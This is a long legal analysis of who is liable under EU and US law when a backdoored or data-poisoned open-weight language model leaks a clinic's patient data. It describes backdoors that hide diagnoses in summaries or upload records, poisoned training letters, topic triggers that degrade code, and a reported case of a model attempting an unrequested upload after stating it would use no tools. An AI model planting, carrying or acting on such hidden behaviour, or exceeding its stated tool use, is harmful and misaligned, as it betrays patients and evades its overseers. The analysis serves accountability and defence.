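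Computation is a good basis for the threshold because even a small company can estimate it fairly easily, whereas changes in capabilities are difficult to measure and open to dispute. Setting the threshold high also makes sense because a change that uses a third of the original computation will usually involve enough new data to make a copyright policy and a summary worthwhile. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more computation in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more strictly. The European Commission admits that few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more to do so as modifications use more computation. According to its *General FAQ*, the rule lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

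The objection to the computation threshold is that it measures how much training a model received, and planting a backdoor takes very little. A summariser that secretly copies patients' details may be far more dangerous than the base model, yet its fine-tuner has none of a model provider's duties. The threshold is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding, so an authority could argue that a particular backdoor counts as a significant change. That would be hard to argue for a backdoor that leaks data, because the attacker takes care not to change the model's general abilities.

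But a lower threshold wouldn't stop many attackers. A fine-tuner above the threshold only has to document the change and the new data, and one who uses an open-source licence can avoid most of that. A dishonest fine-tuner would leave the poisoned examples out of the summary. The missing duties matter more when the fine-tuner is honest, because a record of where the letters came from would help an investigator trace a poisoned delivery. For that purpose, a rule requiring anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model commercially to name its base model and data sources, however little computation they used, would be more useful than a lower threshold.

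### Software as a product

The AI Act gives patients no right to compensation. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) gives injured people that right, but only for certain kinds of damage. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have to write it into their national laws. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

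The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and it counts whoever develops an AI system as a manufacturer. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. This exclusion seems unlikely to cover a weights file. A publisher might argue that the file is information because it contains only numbers, but nobody reads the numbers, and any harm comes from running them. The directive also counts intangible items as components, so a base model can be a component of the summariser built on it.

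Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, for example when the product doesn't meet security requirements that are relevant to safety. The public is surely entitled to expect that a model has no hidden behaviour that sends patients' details to a stranger. Whether confidentiality counts as safety is less certain, because the directive is meant to protect health and property. A court might distinguish between a flaw that could lead to a wrong dose and one that only reveals a diagnosis.

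The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard with a backdoor that experts can barely detect. The directive allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect is likely. A decoded summary or an upload log might well be enough for this, even if nobody had found the trigger. The manufacturer can then try to prove that there was no defect.

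A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The company's own lack of skill is not a defence. Scanners miss many backdoors, so a company that unknowingly received a tampered base model could have a defence. This defence would be harder to use if the poisoned examples were visible in the company's own training data and it had failed to read them. Member states can exclude the defence for particular types of product.

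### Whether a leak counts as damage

The directive compensates people only for personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. A leak doesn't destroy or corrupt data, because the original stays unchanged. The directive's recitals distinguish leaks from destruction and corruption, and add that privacy infringements should not "by themselves" trigger liability.

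A leak can still cause damage that the directive covers. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a patient who becomes seriously depressed after a neighbour learns their diagnosis may have a claim. The table shows how these rules apply to several possible consequences of a backdoor, assuming the patient can prove the defect and what it caused.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
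|---|---|
| A stranger reads a patient's diagnosis | No |
| The patient is upset but not ill | No |
| The patient develops a medically recognised illness as a result | Probably |
| An employer reads the diagnosis and dismisses the patient | Not the lost wages by themselves |
| An intruder uses a leaked password to delete a patient's private photographs | Probably |
| An intruder deletes the clinic's records | No, because the clinic uses them professionally |
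| A hidden code distorts a dose in a summary and the patient takes too much | Yes, if it injures the patient |

The third case is the most open to dispute. A manufacturer would argue that the recitals leave data leaks to data protection law, and that a patient shouldn't be able to get around this with a doctor's certificate. The patient's argument seems stronger. The list of damage includes psychological illness without limiting how the product causes it, and the words "by themselves" suggest that an invasion of privacy can lead to liability if it results in further harm. No court has yet ruled on this.

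A GDPR compensation claim will therefore be more useful to most victims of a leak, because it covers distress that never becomes an illness. But that claim may only be possible against the clinic, while the directive allows claims against the companies that made the summariser. A patient who meets the conditions of both laws can use both.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped people prove fault in national courts when AI harmed them, including in ways that product liability law doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for new rules with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The same month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's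 centrist groups disagree about bringing liability rules back.

### Free models and modified models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who fine-tunes a model as a hobby and uploads it to a hub is therefore not liable under it. A company can't rely on this exemption just because it charges nothing. If it gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services, it is probably acting commercially.

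If a company builds a hobbyist's model into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects. This protects volunteers, but it also means a company should check free models carefully before selling anything based on them. A disclaimer in the model's licence doesn't limit what the company owes a person injured by the product.

The exemption could also protect a thief who poses as a hobbyist. The recitals may prevent this, because they treat software as commercial if its supplier provides it in exchange for personal data and uses the data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A free summariser that secretly collects patients' details arguably fits that description. But this may not count as an "exchange", because neither the clinic nor its patients agreed to give up anything.

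Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer too. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. The amount of computation used for the modification doesn't matter. The Commission states that its guidelines on general-purpose models don't apply to liability law, so a fine-tuner can't use the one-third compute threshold as a defense.

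A publisher of open weights expects people to fine-tune them, so an ordinary summariser might not meet this test. This may matter little in practice, because a company that develops a summariser and sells it under its own name is its manufacturer anyway. The clinic is normally only a user, but if it built its own assistant from a downloaded model, it would probably also count as a manufacturer, because the directive includes those who develop a product for their own use.

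### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for commercial software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw has had 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning, and must also inform affected users. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, including taking proper care when using other people's components.

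This Act could help the clinic. The GDPR doesn't require an honest fine-tuner to warn the clinic about a backdoor, but this Act would probably require a commercial fine-tuner to do so if it finds out that its summariser is leaking letters. The duty is clearest if the fine-tuner supplies a finished program, because a bare weights file may not count as a product under the Act. The Act also doesn't apply to medical devices, which have their own rules.

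The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can't fine it. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model is not a steward, and a hub that only stores the file probably isn't one either.

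Under the omnibus, a high-risk system covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it has satisfied the corresponding requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. How well this protects against backdoors will depend largely on whether the compliance checks cover the model's training as well as the ordinary software around it.

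### Applying the rules to the three variants

Assume that a leak has made one of the clinic's patients ill, and that the fine-tuner sold the summariser after 9 December 2026.

In the publisher variant, the base model is a defective component. If the publisher supplied it commercially, the patient can claim full compensation from either the publisher or the fine-tuner, even though the fine-tuner did nothing wrong. A publisher outside the EU may be hard to sue, so the patient will probably choose the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner can then try to recover the money from the publisher, unless the publisher is a small company and the fine-tuner gave up that right in their contract.

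The fine-tuner could use a defence available to people who modify a product, and argue that the defect lay in a part it hadn't changed. This is most convincing if it trained only an adapter and left the base weights alone. It is weaker if full fine-tuning changed every weight, and weaker still for the backdoors of Gloaguen and colleagues, which become active only when the customer trains the model further. A court might not allow this defence if it saw the base model as a component of the fine-tuner's product. In that case, the fine-tuner's better argument is that nobody could have discovered the backdoor.

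Under the AI Act, a fine-tuner that builds a system on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, if the model's publisher has failed to meet its duties. The Commission can then require the publisher to withdraw the model.

In the fine-tuner variant, the publisher has a good defence because its model had no defect at release. The fine-tuner is liable as the manufacturer and can't claim that the defect was undiscoverable, since it planted the backdoor. The patient is more likely to have trouble finding the fine-tuner and getting it to pay. If the summariser had been uploaded for free under an open licence, the patient would first have to show that the fine-tuner was acting commercially. The AI Act adds almost nothing here, because the fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold and the summariser probably isn't high-risk.

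In the poisoned-data variant, the honest fine-tuner is liable even though an outsider caused the defect. The directive doesn't allow a manufacturer to reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the damage. The fine-tuner also had the poisoned letters, so it would struggle to prove that nobody could have found the defect. This outcome seems fair, even if it is harsh on a small company, because the fine-tuner chose the supplier and could have checked the delivery, while the patient had no part in either decision.

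A collection of letters looks more like information than software, so it probably isn't a product under the directive. In that case, the patient would have no claim against the supplier of the letters as a manufacturer. The fine-tuner would have to recover its loss through its contract with the supplier or by proving fault under national law. A clinic that loses money because of the leak would also have to rely on contract or fault, since the directive compensates only individuals.

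## Licences, negligence and computer crime in the United States

If the clinic were in the United States, no single law like the GDPR would govern the leak. Prosecutors, regulators and patients would each use different federal and state laws. Most of these laws are older than language models.

### Prosecuting whoever planted the backdoor

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. One of its offences applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation.

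Model weights fit the first part of that wording fairly easily, since a file of numbers is at least information. According to Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, a guide from the research service of the US Congress, the phrase seems to cover anything that can affect how a computer operates. Courts also interpret "transmission" broadly. One appeals court applied the word to code that someone had inserted into one system and that later reached hand-held computers. A backdoor in a base model reaches the clinic in a similar way, inside a summariser made by someone else.

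Damage is harder to prove. The statute, *18 USC § 1030*, defines it as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The definition doesn't mention confidentiality, and a summariser that leaks a diagnosis leaves the patient's record unchanged and available. Courts have disagreed about whether secretly copying data impairs its integrity. A federal court in Washington State accepted that it does in *Shurgard v. Safeguard* (2000), and one in Illinois rejected that view in *Garelli Wong v. Nichols* (2008). Damage would be much easier to prove if an agent leaked a password and an intruder used it to delete files.

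The Act also makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and this offence doesn't require damage. It fits an agent that uploads patients' details, because the attacker uses the model to get into the clinic's computer, much as with spyware. The offence is harder to apply to hidden text, because the attacker only reads a letter that the clinic chose to send. It also may not cover the theft of training queries through a public chat service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed into part of a computer don't break this law by misusing what they find there.

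Prosecutors could also use the wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to defraud that use interstate communications and which Berris describes as a frequent choice in computer cases. Offering a spying tool as a helpful summariser is deceptive, but the scheme must aim to obtain money or property, and a court might not regard a diagnosis as either. A federal law on health records seems to fit better. It punishes anyone who, without authorisation, knowingly obtains identifiable patient information held by a clinic, with up to ten years in prison if the purpose is commercial gain or malicious harm.

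All of these crimes require a guilty state of mind. For the transmission offence, the government must prove that the defendant knowingly sent the code and intended the damage. Berris writes that someone who unsuspectingly forwards an email with malware attached would almost certainly not be guilty. A fine-tuner who unknowingly passes on a publisher's backdoor is in the same position. Researchers who plant backdoors to study them are also unlikely to be charged, because the Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to prosecute good-faith security research.

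Finding and arresting the culprit may be the biggest obstacle. A hub account can be anonymous, and the attacker may live in a country that doesn't extradite people to the United States. The law applies to acts committed abroad, as a federal court held in the case of a Russian hacker, *United States v. Ivanov* (2001). Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States, but suspects whom investigators have identified can be arrested when they travel. Spanish police arrested another Russian, Peter Levashov, while he was on holiday in Spain, and he later pleaded guilty to running a network of infected computers.

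### What the licences disclaim

Victims who can't reach the attacker may turn to the companies that passed the model on. Those companies will cite the licence. The three common licences for open-weight models all disclaim responsibility.

- The Apache 2.0 licence offers the work "on an 'AS IS' BASIS, WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND".
- The MIT licence adds that the authors shall not be liable for "ANY CLAIM, DAMAGES OR OTHER LIABILITY".
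- Meta's Llama licence excludes certain losses "UNDER ANY THEORY OF LIABILITY", and it names negligence and product liability among those theories.

The warranty disclaimer is in capital letters because American sales law requires a seller's disclaimer of the basic promise that goods are fit for ordinary use to be conspicuous.

A licence is an agreement between the licensor and the licensee. The clinic accepted the terms when it downloaded the summariser, so they may prevent it from recovering its own losses, but its patients never agreed to them. The Apache licence limits only what a contributor owes "to You", meaning the licensee. American courts long ago abandoned the idea that a manufacturer owes care only to its own customers, most famously in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), where a man hurt by a collapsing wheel successfully sued the carmaker although he had bought the car from a dealer.

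The Llama licence requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If a patient sued Meta over the clinic's summaries, Meta could try to make the clinic pay its costs. Courts generally refuse to enforce terms like these to protect someone who committed fraud or caused the harm deliberately, so a fine-tuner who planted the backdoor couldn't rely on them.

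### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. State courts decide most of these questions, and they disagree about whether there is a general duty to protect personal data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital group owed its employees reasonable care when it stored their data on a computer connected to the internet. A year later, in *Department of Labor v. McConnell*, Georgia's highest court found that a state agency owed no such general duty to people whose details it had sent out by mistake. A patient might therefore lose in Georgia with a claim that would win in Pennsylvania, though the confidential relationship between a clinic and its patients is a stronger basis for a duty than the plaintiffs had in either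 case.

A well-known test of whether someone was careless comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size, skipping the precaution is negligent when

$$B<P\times L$$

This resembles the earlier calculation for scanning under European law, which suggested that a small clinic could reasonably skip a scan. The result is different for a commercial fine-tuner in the poisoned-data variant. Suppose it sells the summariser to 200 clinics with 5,000 patients each, and a leak would cost each patient $500. The total loss would be $500 million. If one delivery of letters in 10,000 is poisoned, and reading the letters would reveal the poisoning half the time, reading them prevents an expected loss of

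$$0.0001\times0.5\times\$500{,}000{,}000=\$25{,}000$$

Reading 5,000 letters at a minute each takes about 83 hours, which costs roughly $4,200 at $50 an hour. The inputs are again guesses, but reading the letters would be worthwhile even if the risk were a fifth as large. A publisher can't have people read the trillions of words that go into a base model, so the same test requires much less of that publisher.

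The fine-tuner's defence will be that a criminal caused the leak. An unforeseeable crime usually breaks the chain of causation, but a crime is no excuse if the danger of that very crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Pennsylvania's court rejected this defence in the UPMC case. Data poisoning would be hard to call unforeseeable in 2026, since NIST and Microsoft have both published warnings about it. The fine-tuner has a better argument if the poisoned letters looked ordinary, because reading them would not have prevented the leak and so the failure to read them didn't cause it.

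Patients seeking damages in federal court must also show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses sue for damages over those reports, because a risk of future harm alone was not enough. A patient whose diagnosis is hidden in a letter to their family doctor and has not been decoded is in a similar position to the other 6,332. Such patients are better off under European law, where a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

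### Treating a model as a product

Under strict product liability, patients would not have to prove carelessness, because in most states a commercial seller is liable for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. This rule would not normally cover someone who uploads a free model as a hobby.

American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and an appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable because the ideas in a book aren't a product. The judges suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might be different.

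The leading decision on AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also let the mother pursue Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google had helped to build its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

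A backdoor is clearly part of a model's design, not an idea that the model expresses. If other courts follow the Florida decision, a patient could sue the fine-tuner as the manufacturer and, in the publisher variant, a commercial publisher as the maker of a defective component. But product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so a patient who is only embarrassed by a leak will probably get nothing, as under the EU's product liability directive.

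The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue the attacker, but it expressly rules out claims for negligent design or manufacture of software.

### What the clinic owes its patients

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to clinics that bill insurers electronically, which most American clinics do. Its security rule requires an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to patients' electronic records, and a clinic that gives those records to a downloaded model should include the model in that analysis. A company that runs the summariser for the clinic has its own duties under HIPAA, but a fine-tuner who only supplies a copy of the model does not. European law divides responsibility in the same way.

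HIPAA also limits disclosures to the minimum necessary. This supports removing a patient's psychiatric history before the model summarises records about a broken leg for an insurer. However, the limit doesn't apply to disclosures to another doctor for treatment, so HIPAA gives less protection to details that a model hides in a letter to a specialist.

A clinic can suffer a breach without having broken the rules. In 2021, a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the M.D. Anderson cancer centre in Texas over a stolen laptop and two lost memory sticks, none of them encrypted. The court reasoned that the rule required the centre to have a mechanism for encryption, and that it had one even though some staff hadn't used it.

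The clinic must tell affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, compared with 72 hours for telling the authority in Europe. The clinic must also presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. Every state has its own notification law as well, often with a different deadline. Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself, but some state courts let them use its rules to show what reasonable care required.

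The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against businesses whose poor security is unfair to consumers. The security practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Patients can hardly avoid a backdoor in software they have never heard of. An appeals court confirmed the agency's power over data security in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), but in 2018 another threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without specifying what that meant. An order about backdoors would have the same problem while there is no agreed, reliable test for them. The FTC can also act against deception, so a fine-tuner who advertised the summariser as private without any basis could face action even if someone else planted the backdoor.

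California's general privacy law lets people claim between $107 and $799 each, without proving a loss, if a business's unreasonable security led to the theft of certain unencrypted data. The law exempts medical records covered by HIPAA or the state's medical privacy act, so it matters more to companies that use models to process other customer data.

The medical privacy act is more dangerous for the clinic. It allows $1,000 for each patient whose information a clinic negligently releases, which would be $5 million for 5,000 patients. But in *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a California appeals court dismissed claims over the theft of a computer holding the records of more than four million people, because nobody had shown that anyone had looked at the records. An upload log could help patients overcome this obstacle by showing that their details went to a server somebody had set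 up to collect them. Patients whose details were sent as a code in a letter would have to find someone who had read the code.

### The House report on Chinese models

The best-known American proposals about hidden behaviour in open-weight models focus on where the models come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation. The report compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

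Much of the report concerns Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, which is similar to how the clinic uses its summariser but on a far larger scale. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the base model. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models.

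The report's twelve recommendations include an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

Chinese companies may have a motive to plant backdoors, or may be forced to. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) points out that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work. Anyone who uses a model on a server in China is sending data there, whether or not the model has a backdoor, but this is not evidence about what downloaded weights contain. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), the committees themselves accept that running the models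 in the United States substantially reduces the risk of data going directly to China.

### Evidence of backdoors in Chinese models

No one had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to a Rest of World article summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). Two sets of findings come close to documenting one, but neither is conclusive.

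In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing. The model had been asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and had just stated that it would use no tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the upload. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere, which sells competing models, said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), researchers quoted in the press thought a training quirk more likely.

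The security company Check Point then replayed the unfinished command 64 times, and the model filled in 52 different destinations. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, concludes that this weakens the idea of one planted address. Wes adds that the replays began after the model had already started the command, so they can't show how often it would start an upload on its own. On this reading, the released evidence supports the claim that the model acted unsafely but doesn't prove a backdoor. That seems right, because a thief needs the data to arrive at a particular place, and most of the 52 destinations would have been useless.

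The incident also weakens an inference from the *SilentCall* experiments, where clean models never made the malicious call in 1,000 triggered requests. If a model does something once in 100,000 calls, a test of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of catching it:

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{1000}\approx0.01$$

A single unexplained upload in a clinic's log is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than those tests suggested. Repeated uploads of real patient data to the same server would still be very hard to explain as a quirk.

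FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) describes tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which a DeepSeek model wrote more flawed code when the prompt mentioned topics sensitive in Beijing. Another company, Hirundo, found that the security of a Qwen model's code varied with the client named in its instructions. Hirundo publishes a modified version of that model, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication by 1 November. A topic that makes code less secure works like a trigger, whether or not anyone intended it, and training a model to censor certain topics could have this side effect. Neither finding involves leaked data.

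A prosecutor would have to prove that somebody planted the behaviour, but a patient bringing a negligence or product liability claim would only have to show that the model was unsafe and, for negligence, that the defendant should have done something about it.

A ban based on nationality would do little for the clinic, because an American fine-tuner could still add a backdoor to an American model. Katie Paxton-Fear spent less than $100 adding one to an open-weight model in a demonstration. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, calls the Chinese models "raw materials" in Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* and doubts that banning them makes sense. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quotes experts who call the inquiry political and warn of higher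 costs for American companies. The bill of materials is a better idea because it would help trace a backdoor from any country. Cursor's users couldn't tell which base model they depended on until an outsider identified it.

### Whether liability would discourage open release

Fedasiuk argues that no regulatory framework assigns responsibility to people who poison models or to the platforms that distribute them, and calls this untenable. The claim is too strong for poisoners, because several criminal laws apply to them, at least on paper. It is more accurate for everyone else. Section 230 protects hubs from many claims, licences protect publishers from claims by their users, and a patient with no physical injury may have no claim against anyone but the clinic. Fedasiuk wants Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models, and suggests that the Commerce Department require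 hubs to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress and damage to reputation, so it could cover a leaked diagnosis. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would shield developers from many claims when a doctor or another professional uses their AI, if they publish enough about how it works and where it fails. A patient would then have to sue the clinic. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

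Supporters of a shield can argue that the doctor knows the patient and decides what to do with a summary. That makes sense for visible mistakes, such as a wrong dose, but not much for a backdoor, because a doctor can't notice a code hidden in the choice of words.

The main objection to liability is that it would discourage people from releasing open models. A publisher earns nothing from a free download and cannot control how people use the model. One lawsuit from a clinic's patients could cost the publisher more than the model ever brought in. Large companies might respond by keeping their weights private, and small ones by giving up. Clinics would then have to send their letters to somebody else's server, a risk that many of them use open models to avoid. Fedasiuk accepts part of this objection, warning that each new requirement may push developers towards less regulated sites, perhaps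 Chinese ones that do no screening.

Liability can depend on what each party could have done. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a publisher isn't negligent for missing a backdoor that no available method could detect. Strict liability usually applies only to commercial sellers, so hobbyists are mostly protected from it already, and the EU's directive has a similar exemption. Without any liability, the losses from a leak fall on the patients, who had no say in the choice of model and can't insure themselves against it.

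The objection is strongest for publishers who give base models away, because making them pay for backdoors that nobody could have found would discourage releases without preventing many leaks. It is much weaker for a company that sells a medical summariser. Such a company knows what data the model will read, can inspect its own training letters for a few thousand dollars, and can include the cost of insurance in its price. If a law held these companies liable for emotional harm as well as physical injury, and left free publishers under ordinary negligence rules, patients could sue the seller as well as the clinic. The law would not help against an anonymous uploader with no money, so if a clinic downloaded a free summariser from a stranger, its patients could realistically hold only the clinic responsible.
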